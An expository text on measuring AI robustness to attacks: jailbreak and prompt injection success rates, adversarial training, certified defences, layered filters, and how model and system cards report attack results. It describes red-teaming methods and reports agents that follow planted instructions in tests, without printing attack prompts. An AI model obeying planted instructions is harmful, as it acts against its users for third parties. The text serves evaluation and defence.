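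| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rates are lower because successes cluster. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others almost never fail, so extra attempts are often spent on scenarios that have already failed or are unlikely to. For example, the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would fit if 22% of scenarios were vulnerable and each attempt on those succeeded 14% of the time. The average success rate would then be 0.22 × 0.14 = 3.1% per attempt, and at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in about 20% of all scenarios.

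Clustering lowers the overall rate, but some users face a higher risk than that rate suggests. In this example, a company whose use resembles the vulnerable scenarios would face a 90% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts. Readers can't tell this from the single-attempt rate or the 15-attempt rate, so they also need to know how many scenarios failed and which ones. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen, 0.54% of attack attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

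### When every attack fails

A test with no successful attacks still leaves room for a real failure rate above zero. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 browsed the web with extra safeguards switched on, and no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. To find the highest failure rate p that fits this result, we can ask when a run of 129 scenarios without a failure would become a 1-in-20 event:

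(1 − p)^129 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) = 2.3%

If the true failure rate were higher than 2.3%, a test this size would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this limit, and here it also gives 2.3%.

The 2.3% is a limit on the share of scenarios in which an attacker with ten attempts would succeed. The attacker had ten attempts in each scenario, or 1,290 altogether, but dividing 3 by 1,290 to get a limit of 0.23% would be wrong because attempts within a scenario are not independent. If nine attacks fail in one scenario, a tenth will probably fail there too, and their failure is little evidence about a scenario nobody tested.

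The calculation also assumes that future scenarios and attacks will come from the same distribution as those in the test. A new kind of attack falls outside that distribution, so no number of failed attempts with old methods can put an upper bound on its success rate.

Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, discusses a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw assistant and trick it into revealing a secret. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6, and all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts had been independent draws from a fixed pool, the success rate would almost certainly be below 0.05%. But VentureBeat reports that in one of Anthropic's tests of the same model working through a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts.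 The setting and the attackers both differed, and either could explain the contrast. Willison thinks developers' training has made such attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss small on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small on the worst permitted version of each example:

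minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Researchers call this a min-max problem because the attacker maximizes the loss inside the brackets while the defender minimizes the resulting value. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. They attack each batch of images, update the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images, and then use the updated network to compute attacks on the next batch, so that the attacks always target the current model. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on a fixed collection of old attacks has repeatedly failed, first for images and now for language models.

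With this method, each update takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary training step, because it adds seven steps of PGD that each take about as much as an ordinary step. The model in first place on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for Mądry's, but progress has slowed. That model dates from 2024 and was still first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best model in RobustBench has an ordinary accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of only 42.66%.

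The measured loss of ordinary accuracy depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. The first-place CIFAR-10 model scores 1.1 percentage points less than the much smaller undefended network in the same ranking. It makes more than twelve times as many errors on ordinary pictures as the best undefended models, which reach 99.5% accuracy. Bunzel compared nearly all of 186 robust models with undefended counterparts. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100 for changes of up to 8/255, and 8.5 on ImageNet for changes of up to 4/255. About half of these comparisons used an undefended model of a related design because no figure existed for the exact one.

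Adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust. It makes the model resist attacks similar to those used in training, under the same limit on perturbation size, measured the same way. The Go experiments show how poorly this resistance can carry over to slightly different attacks. Adversarial training is also harder to apply to language models, because nobody has an attack for them that is as fast and strong as PGD. One well-known automated method takes 256,000 queries to optimise 20 tokens, which is far too slow to repeat for every training example.

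### Guarantees from random noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, gives a proof of robustness for randomised smoothing. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each one, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

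Suppose the most common label has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂. The returned label then can't change as long as the L2 size of the perturbation is below

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two values are +1.28 and −1.28:

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between the two labels. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the image lies 1.28 standard deviations from that boundary, or 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. An attacker who moves the image less than that leaves more than half of the copies on the correct side, so the vote doesn't change. This holds however the attacker found the perturbation, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

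The guarantee is only that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct, and it applies only to changes measured by L2 size. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74, far outside a radius of 0.64. For ImageNet, Cohen's group could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of test images when the L2 size of the change was below 0.5. Spread evenly over a typical ImageNet input, a change of that size is about a third of one brightness step per value.

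The main drawback is the computation needed at the time of use. Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly, so the system has to estimate it from a sample and allow for sampling error. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, p₁ is at least 93% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75 for σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 1.9, so a thousand times as much computation multiplies the radius by about 2.5. More noise would also increase the radius, but it hides details that the classifier needs, so ordinary accuracy falls.

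Other methods prove robustness directly for L-infinity changes. One small network in RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between the two, so it is known almost exactly, which is unusual. The tradeoff is an ordinary accuracy of only 44.73%.

### Safeguards around the model

Developers of language models usually add safeguards as well as training the model itself. One classifier may check the model's inputs and another its outputs, or a monitor may check the model's reasoning before the model answers. These safeguards can be much cheaper than retraining, and the developer can update them when a new attack appears.

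Two layers protect better than one, but the benefit shrinks when both miss the same attacks. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks will get past both. If the filters were trained on the same collection of known attacks, they might miss the same ones, and up to 10% would get through. An attacker who can see the filters' results will also look for inputs that both miss. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters did not stop their attacks, although they still recommend filters as a lightweight way to stop less skilled attackers.

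Layers of defense that check different things should share fewer weaknesses. In the browser test with 129 scenarios, one of Anthropic's safeguards examined the content Claude Opus 5 read and another examined the actions it was about to take. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

Safeguards cause false alarms. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages would block 10,000 a day on a service that receives a million harmless messages daily. A stricter filter catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary users. Many of the successful injections in the tests by Nasr's group looked like routine office instructions, which a filter could hardly block without also blocking real ones. No filter comes with a guarantee like that of randomised smoothing. A developer who needs to be certain that an agent won't cause a particular harm has to remove its ability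 to do so, for example by not giving it access to payments.

### One message or a whole conversation

The result of a jailbreak test depends heavily on whether the attacker may continue after a refusal. In May 2026 the technology company Cisco published a test of 15 closed models from five developers, with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks that took several turns. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* gives these figures:

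| Model | Attack success, single turn | Attack success, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | low single digits | 11–16% |
| GPT-5.4 | low single digits | nearly 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 18% | 73% |
| Nova 2 Lite | relatively high | about 8% |

The two tests ranked the models differently. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did comparatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate over several turns. For more than half the models, the rates on the two tests differed by at least 15 percentage points. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate, 88%, with its reasoning mode switched off. Switching it on roughly halved the rate, and Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or model card that reported such an effect.

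An attacker who is allowed several turns can stop after the first, so the best possible attack can't become less successful when more turns are available. If the measured success rate falls, as it did for Nova, the two tests must have used different requests, methods or standards for success. Cisco's figures therefore don't isolate the effect of the extra turns, but they do show that a single-turn score is a poor guide to a model's behaviour over a conversation. The single-turn failures also included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives dangerous technical help.

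### The cost of finding an attack

A success rate doesn't measure how much effort an attacker needs, so FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, estimated the price of that effort. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tried 1,000 random combinations, and 500 that an experienced tester had put together, on leading models from four developers. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it worked for more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

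| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 by expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The cost depends mainly on how many combinations an attacker must pay to test. About one random combination in 16 worked on Grok and one in 56 on Gemini. An experienced attacker would need only one or two tries on average for either model, so the cost estimates apply to a beginner with good tools.

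For the two models that resisted every attack, FAR.AI could calculate only a lower limit on the cost of finding one that works. As with the 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3% even after 1,000 failed tries, so an attacker might have to test more than 300 combinations to find one that works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the lower limit at about $14,000 and calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

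That caution is justified, because the test left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues say these can work particularly well against the most robust models but would have cost too much to run on this scale. The counts are also probably too low, because the automated grader missed 23.6% of the successes that people had identified, while it wrongly reported success for only 2.3% of failures. If it missed the same share for every jailbreak, one that really worked for 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold.

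A price still has advantages over a success rate. It shows the difference between a defence that slows attackers down and one that does nothing. The tests by Nasr's group ignore that difference on purpose. The grader is also unlikely to account for a gap as wide as the one between $58 and $14,000. But the price applies to only one kind of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 jailbreaks, yet in Anthropic's test it followed planted instructions 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

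Many organisations that publish such figures have a commercial interest in them. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, and alarming results help sell those products. Gray Swan sells attack testing to developers and built the tests that Anthropic uses to compare its models with its competitors'. FAR.AI is a nonprofit but does testing work for AI companies. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but they are a reason to check the choice of attacks, scenarios and grading rules, since each can change a ranking.

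### Why testing is getting harder

Rando and colleagues argue that the field has moved on to problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate, before solving the simple ones. For language models, there is no agreement on how much an attacker may change the input or on what counts as an error. Even for small changes to images, where everyone can agree on both, researchers spent years publishing defences that didn't work.

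Nasr and colleagues' experience supports this. A short program finds failures in image models far better than any person could, but skilled people still beat programs at attacking language models. A thorough test of a language model therefore needs experts, who are expensive and differ in ability. The graders are another weak point because they are usually language models themselves, and an automated attack may learn to fool the grader instead of the model under test. For this reason, Nasr's group checked all its successful attacks by hand.

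Recent models, however, resist attacks that worked easily a year or two earlier, and two of the four models in FAR.AI's ranking withstood every jailbreak in a large collection. This progress also makes older tests less useful. Anthropic has dropped one prompt injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the benchmark barely distinguished one from the next. A perfect score on an old benchmark could mean that a model is robust, or only that it has learned to resist the attacks in that benchmark, and testers need new attacks to find out which.

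## What a model card should record about attacks

A company that buys a traffic-sign classifier will rarely test it against attacks before putting it into a car. The company relies on what the developer has tested and written down, and for many models the main document is the model card.

### The nine sections of a model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. It mainly addressed models that work worse for some people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and the little documentation that came with such models would not have warned a buyer. A model card therefore gives separate results for different groups of people, and for combinations such as older men. The table lists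 the card's nine sections and the information about attacks that each could hold.

| Section | What it covers | Where attacks would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence | The exact version that testers attacked |
| Intended use | Uses, users and uses out of scope | Uses that are unsafe if somebody wants to fool the model |
| Factors | Groups of people, cameras and other instruments, lighting and other surroundings | Attacks, as one more condition that changes performance |
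| Metrics | Measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Robust accuracy or attack success rate |
| Evaluation data | Test data and the reasons for choosing it | How testers made the attacked inputs |
| Training data | The same for training, where possible | Whether the developer used adversarial training, and within what limit |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and combination of factors | Results for each attack and each class |
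| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, harms, mitigations | Who would suffer from a successful attack |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, further tests | Attacks that nobody has tried |

Yet none of the nine sections has a prompt about attackers. "Adversarial testing" appears only near the end of the paper, in a list of other ways to make models more transparent. The closest prompt is about evaluation data, for which Mitchell and colleagues recommend including challenging cases. For example, developers might test a workplace model on children and elderly people too. Those are still ordinary inputs, and the results for each group are still averages, so they don't show how the model performs on the worst input in any group, which is what an attacker looks for.

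A developer who thinks only about accidents can therefore complete every section without considering attacks. Neither of the paper's two sample cards covers them. One describes a classifier that detects abusive comments, which has obvious adversaries because people who post abuse have the same reason as spammers to misspell words. The card rules out fully automated moderation but doesn't cover evasion.

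### Forms that include security

IBM researchers had proposed a longer form shortly before. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea of a supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that a product meets a standard and gives the evidence. A FactSheet describes a whole AI service, which may combine several models with other software. This scope works well for documenting attacks, because defenses such as filters and query limits belong to the service rather than to any one model. Partnership on AI's *3.4.2.3 Evaluation* likewise recommends that documentation of a whole system cover its vulnerability to adversarial inputs and any mitigations.

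The security section of a FactSheet covers much of what a buyer needs to know about attacks. In it, the supplier explains how someone could attack or abuse the service, and whether anyone has checked its robustness against adversarial attacks. If so, the supplier should describe the types of attack, the methods and the results.

Arnold's group also filled in the form for two invented services, and the answers show how a good question can get a poor answer. The supplier of a fingerprint checker names two kinds of attack, cites an article on the methods and concludes, "Our service passed these tests." The supplier gives no success rates or numbers of attempts. One of the attacks, hill climbing, normally alters a fake fingerprint step by step to raise the match score, but this service returns only yes or no, so a buyer would need to know whether the testers had adapted the attack. The second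 supplier, whose service tracks trending topics, answers "Yes" and then describes a filter for misleading feedback instead of a test.

Arnold and colleagues expect real suppliers to give much more detail. They also propose that suppliers issue a new FactSheet whenever the service changes and never remove test results, though they may add new ones. This rule is useful because it would stop suppliers from quietly dropping a bad result.

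Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes adding a tenth section to the model card itself. It has five parts:

- Risk analysis: how sensitive the data is, how widely people will use the model, who will have what kind of access, and what an attacker could gain.
- Training and evaluation data: where the data came from, and whether the developer cleaned it or used adversarial training.
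- Model security: measures applied to the model, such as combining several models or inspecting one for tampering, and whether it has a watermark.
- Protections against theft and inference (working out what was in the training data): limits on queries, monitoring of users' behaviour, and ordinary measures such as logins.
- Security testing: whether anyone has tested the model's security, and with what results.

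Appel argues that existing standards have no security section. This is true of model cards, but FactSheets have one. A bigger weakness is that only the last of the five parts records results, while the others record circumstances or precautions. A developer could list adversarial training, a query limit and a watermark without revealing how often attacks succeed.

No one has shown that the tenth section makes models safer. Appel suggests testing this in future work by having an organisation require the section from some of its staff, then run the same attacks on systems documented with and without it. If the section works by making developers think about security, the systems documented with it should resist more attacks.

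Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, focus on how developers report evaluations of general-purpose models. They reviewed 68 papers and found that readers often can't reproduce results, find or interpret them, or hold anyone to account for them. An EvalCard gives the benchmark, metric and prompting method for each score. It also has rows for safety tests and for risk assessments by outsiders, and the developer should provide a way to challenge the card's claims.

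The group filled in sample cards using information that developers had already published. For OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a small open language model, the safety row contains a score of 80.6 on one benchmark, with "N.A." in place of the metric. A reader can't tell whether the model refused 80.6% of harmful requests or the score measures something else. For Qwen3-4B-Base, from Alibaba, every safety cell contains "N.A." The safety rows also have no place to record what the attacker knew or how many attempts they had.

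### What a buyer needs to know

The entry should give the model's version and configuration, because someone deciding whether to use the model first needs results for the right version. In the sample card for the abuse detector, version 1 performs poorly on comments that contain words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 does much better. Results under attack can also change between versions, and Cisco's tests of Grok with and without its reasoning mode showed that they can change with settings too.

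The model card should also state which safeguards were on during the attacks, and preferably give results with and without them. A company that downloads a model's weights may not get the filters the developer runs around its own service.

The card should next state the threat model, so that a buyer can compare the attacker in the test with the attackers the product will face. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues provides a shared vocabulary, so that "black-box" means the same thing in two developers' entries. The card should list the number of attempts on a separate line, because developers often leave it out.

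The entry should include each attack's name, its main settings and whether the testers adapted it to this model and its defences. It is useful to record that the testers tried no adaptive attack, because buyers then know that a determined attacker could probably lower the measured robustness.

A model card should report results on ordinary and attacked inputs side by side, with the counts behind each percentage. Zero successful attacks in 10 independent attempts and zero in 1,000 both appear as 0%, but by the calculation used earlier for Anthropic's browser test, the first result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

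An average can't show whether a sign classifier fails on stop signs or on parking signs, so the entry should also describe known failures, with at least one example. It should rule out uses for which those failures would be dangerous, since the developer usually knows the model better than the buyer. It should also give the date of the test and the date of the next test, because researchers keep finding new attacks.

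An entry for a language model can use the same fields, but some need more explanation. The threat model has to specify whether the attacker is the user or someone who plants text for an agent to read, and how many turns the attacker gets. The entry should also explain how the testers judged whether a reply was harmful and how often their grader was wrong. Developers of the most capable models report some of this in system cards.

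### A vague entry and a useful one

SignReader is an invented road sign classifier, and every figure in the table is invented too. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Field | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | SignReader | SignReader 2.3, for 40 types of sign. Compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. |
| Threat model | Adversarial attacks | In both tests, the attacker knows the weights and wants any wrong label. Test A: changes each pixel value by up to 4/255. Test B: puts printed stickers on up to 10% of a real sign. |
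| Attacks | State-of-the-art methods | A: AutoAttack, then a version of PGD adapted to the compression step. B: a version of RP2 adapted to this model. |
| Attempts | Not stated | A: ten random starts per image for PGD. B: 40 sticker designs, with one drive past each. |
| Results | Over 96% accuracy and excellent robustness | Ordinary accuracy: 96.2% of 4,000 images (95.6–96.8%). A: 54.1% robust accuracy on 1,000 of those images (51.0–57.2%); 68.3% under AutoAttack alone. B: 9 of 40 designs caused a wrong label in most video frames (12–38%). |
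| Safeguards | Several layers of protection | Check against a map of known signs: off in the results above. B with the check on: 4 of 40 designs succeeded (4–23%). |
| Known failures | Unusual inputs may cause errors | With the check off, 8 of 20 designs worked on stop signs and 1 of 20 on speed limit signs. Example: two grey strips on a stop sign produced "Speed limit 50" in 71% of frames. |
| Uses ruled out | Use responsibly | Any system that decides whether to brake from this model's output alone. Not tested: night, snow, fake signs, altered training data. |
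| Date and next test | Tested regularly | August 2026. Next test after any change to the weights, camera or compression, and by February 2027 at the latest. |

The vague entry would not help anyone choose, though it could be honest. With the useful entry, a company that makes a display to remind drivers of the speed limit might accept the model, because only one of 20 designs worked on speed limit signs and the driver can still look at the sign. A company that makes an automatic brake should not rely on the model, because eight of 20 designs worked on stop signs.

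With only 20 designs, the true success rate on stop signs could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. The buyer can reject the model for braking without a more exact figure. An attacker who owns the same car could try designs in private and then use one that works, so the fact that eight designs worked matters more than the rate.

The two figures for test A are also useful. If the developer had stopped after AutoAttack, the card would have overstated the model's robust accuracy by at least 14 percentage points.

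### What developers write

Real model cards rarely contain anything like the useful entry. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined nearly 75,000 models that were on Hugging Face, a leading public site for sharing models, in October 2022. Fewer than half had a card, but those 32,111 models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The group identified the cards' sections by keyword and found one on training in 74.3% of the cards, one on limitations in 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%.

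The cards of the 100 most downloaded models included these sections more often, with 39% covering limitations and 47% covering evaluation. But a limitations section may contain little about how the model fails. Across all the cards, only 27.2% of limitations sections discussed limitations of the model itself, which amounts to about one card in 20. Typical subjects were maximum input length and biases inherited from an older model. Evaluation sections tended to give averages over the whole test set.

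Newer audits do not show a clear improvement. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic extractor on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool filled in the basic required fields for every model but often found little or nothing about limitations or responsible use. It may have missed information that developers put in unexpected places, so the real gaps could be smaller. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) reports that only 5.55% of 5,027 models for software engineering came with evaluation results.

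In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had fields about safety. These fields often contained general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without the test procedure, the failures observed or the adversarial conditions that make the model less safe. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes the same pattern in a sample of 100 cards, about 65% of which mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

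Chae and colleagues also found words related to information security in the documentation of 288 of the 500 models. This is the closest any of these audits comes to counting information about attacks, but a keyword can appear in a general warning as easily as in a test report. Among the 500 models, the number of downloads had almost no relation to the number of governance keywords, so a buyer can't assume that a popular model has a thorough card. The developer mattered more, and models from Meta and Google tended to have more safety keywords than Alibaba's Qwen models.

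### What practitioners know

Some developers know too little about attacks to fill in a section on them. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2020 online survey of 83 people who work with machine learning. The survey asked about evasion, poisoning, impersonation and model inversion, which recovers information about the training data. Although it briefly explained each attack, 24% of the participants had never heard of any of them.

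Lack of concern does not seem to be the main reason. In the same survey, 65% called the security of their models important or very important, and those who rated it higher were not noticeably better informed. People who had worked with machine learning for longer knew more, but those with higher degrees did not. Only 30% had learned about the subject at university.

The survey is small and now six years old, and most participants worked in Europe. It may well have overstated awareness at the time, because participants were unpaid and people interested in security were probably more likely to volunteer. But jailbreaks and prompt injections have since made attacks much better known.

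Practitioners may also worry about attacks other than those researchers study most. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, cites earlier interviews at 28 organisations, where poisoning was the largest concern. A developer with that concern might carefully fill in Appel's section on training data and still have no results on evasion.

### Would a longer form produce better answers?

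More fields could produce more empty answers, and there is some evidence for this objection. In the study by Liang and colleagues, 89.2% of the limitations sections in the top 100 cards contained disclaimers. A disclaimer takes seconds to write and may protect the developer even if nobody has tested the model. By contrast, one of Liang's co-authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models and needed about 40 minutes for each, without running any new attacks.

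Software can fill in a model card's fields faster, but it can't supply results for tests that nobody has run. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write cards from research papers and found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. While building reference cards for the test, they also noticed that three models produced very similar text on ethical considerations, mainly because the sources contained little about them. Requiring text in every field would reward this kind of writing.

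The wording of a field probably matters more than the number of fields. A developer can answer "Describe the risks" with a remark that would fit any model, but must answer "How many attempts did the attacker have?" with a number or admit that there isn't one. The form should accept "not tested" as a complete answer. The row of "N.A." entries for Qwen3-4B-Base is more useful to a buyer than a paragraph of reassurance, because it shows what the buyer would have to test.

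The amount of work can also depend on the stakes. For a hobby project, one line would do: "Nobody has tested this model against deliberate attacks, so do not use it where someone could gain by fooling it." A developer who knows nothing about PGD can write that. The full entry is for models used where an attack could cost money or injure someone. For those models, testing will take far more time than filling in the entry.

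Measurement tools can fill in part of the entry. Liang's group found a section on environmental impact in only 2% of cards, and software had apparently written 84.8% of those sections. The text came from a template, but the group welcomed it because the same tools track the emissions from training. A program that runs AutoAttack could likewise add the version, settings, result and date to a card. People would still have to design the adaptive attacks and decide which uses to rule out. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) takes the different approach of nudging authors as they write.

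No model card format can prevent a developer from choosing a weak attack or leaving out a bad result. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its authors' honesty, and they doubt that standardisation could prevent misleading cards any time soon. But specific claims are easier to check. If an entry names the attack and its settings, a specialist can see whether the test was weak, and anyone with access to the model can try to repeat it. Dhar and colleagues would also name any outside evaluator and link to that evaluator's report.

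A model's robustness is harder to check when the test data is private. In *SPATA*, Vitorino, Maia and colleagues (2025) propose replacing each value in a table with a code for its position in the overall distribution, so that outsiders can study robustness without seeing the original records.

It is unclear whether better entries would lead to better decisions. After Hugging Face published the 42 new cards, weekly downloads of those models rose moderately compared with similar models. This suggests the cards influenced which models people chose, but download counts don't measure whether the models suited those people's purposes.

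## What AI developers now report

Model cards on Hugging Face rarely contain attack results, but the largest AI developers publish some in their system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) has more than 190 pages, about seven of which cover prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has a chapter on jailbreaks and prompt injections. Both companies have since released newer models.

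### Claude Opus 5 in three settings

Anthropic tested how often planted instructions could take over Opus 5 while it wrote code, operated a computer through its screen, or used a web browser. For coding and computer use, Anthropic ran Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and allowed it 200 attempts per scenario. For browser use, professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, with ten attempts per scenario. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. The table shows results with Opus 5's step-by-step reasoning switched on.

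| Setting | No safeguards: attempts | No safeguards: scenarios broken | With safeguards: attempts | With safeguards: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The rates per attempt for coding and computer use are almost the same, but Shade broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 coding attempts succeeded, an average of three or four out of 200 in each broken scenario. In the browser, about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded, all in 11 scenarios, where on average more than four out of ten attempts worked. The browser agent's failures were therefore concentrated in fewer of its scenarios than the coding agent's. A company that wants to use the browser agent would need to know what those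 11 scenarios have in common, which Anthropic doesn't explain.

The safeguards also differ between settings. For coding and computer use, Anthropic switched on probes, which inspect whatever the agent reads before the model acts on it. For the browser, it used "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic ran the browser test in its product Claude Cowork, which always uses the probes, even for customers who leave auto mode off. It left out the probes-only configuration because it wanted to compare the bare model with its safest settings. Customers who rely on the probes alone can therefore only guess that their rate is between 0% and 3.7%.

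Small differences in the number of broken scenarios mean little. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, on the coding scenarios, Shade broke eight with the probes off and 11 with them on, but its success rate per attempt fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%. The higher count probably came from a few rare successes falling in different scenarios, not from the probes making the model more vulnerable.

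Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive. The attacker can tune its attacks on the test scenarios and try many times, while a real attacker risks detection with each attempt. The coding test is less permissive, because Anthropic ran an attacker tuned on earlier models against Opus 5. One tuned on Opus 5 itself would probably do better. The earlier Opus 4.8 had a rate of 7.03% in the same test, and if it was among the models used for tuning, the comparison exaggerates the improvement. Anthropic's previous cards also included results from a bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the newest model directly, but the Opus 5 bounty wasn't ready when the card came out.

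### How the ranking changes

Anthropic ran the same tests on three other Claude models. The table shows attack success rates without safeguards and with reasoning on. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, which reuses attacks from a public competition.

| Model | Coding, per attempt | Computer use, per attempt | Browser, per attempt | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts |
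|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 5.9% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 2.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 5.5% |

The models ranked differently on different tests. Mythos 5 resisted Shade about as well as Opus 5 did, yet nearly 30% of browser attacks succeeded against it. Sonnet 5 did best in coding and in the browser but worst on Gray Swan's benchmark.

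Reasoning doesn't consistently help models resist attacks. Switching it off raised Opus 4.8's attack success rate from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. Anthropic doesn't say why. A developer who honestly reports results for only one reasoning setting could make the same model look twice or half as safe.

Results for a developer's most capable model may not apply to the rest of the family. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic measured attack success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model of that generation, 30.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The most robust model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%.

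### GPT-6 Astra and attackers kept out of training

OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra without the classifiers and other safeguards used in its products. This is a good way to judge the model's own training, but jailbreaking the finished product should be considerably harder.

One test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI had other models, including its automated attacker GPT-Red, write the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI also uses such attackers to produce training data, so a high score might mean only that Astra had learned to recognise their style. To check for this, OpenAI took half of the prompts from a held-out attacker, whose attacks it had not used in training. If a model refuses the familiar half but complies with the held-out half, it has learned to recognise particular attackers rather than harmful requests.

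OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra, with 95% confidence intervals, and notes that older models should be expected to score lower because attackers designed the prompts to defeat them. The test is therefore good evidence that Astra no longer has the known weaknesses, but the gap between the old and new models probably overstates general progress. Future attackers will look for prompts that defeat Astra.

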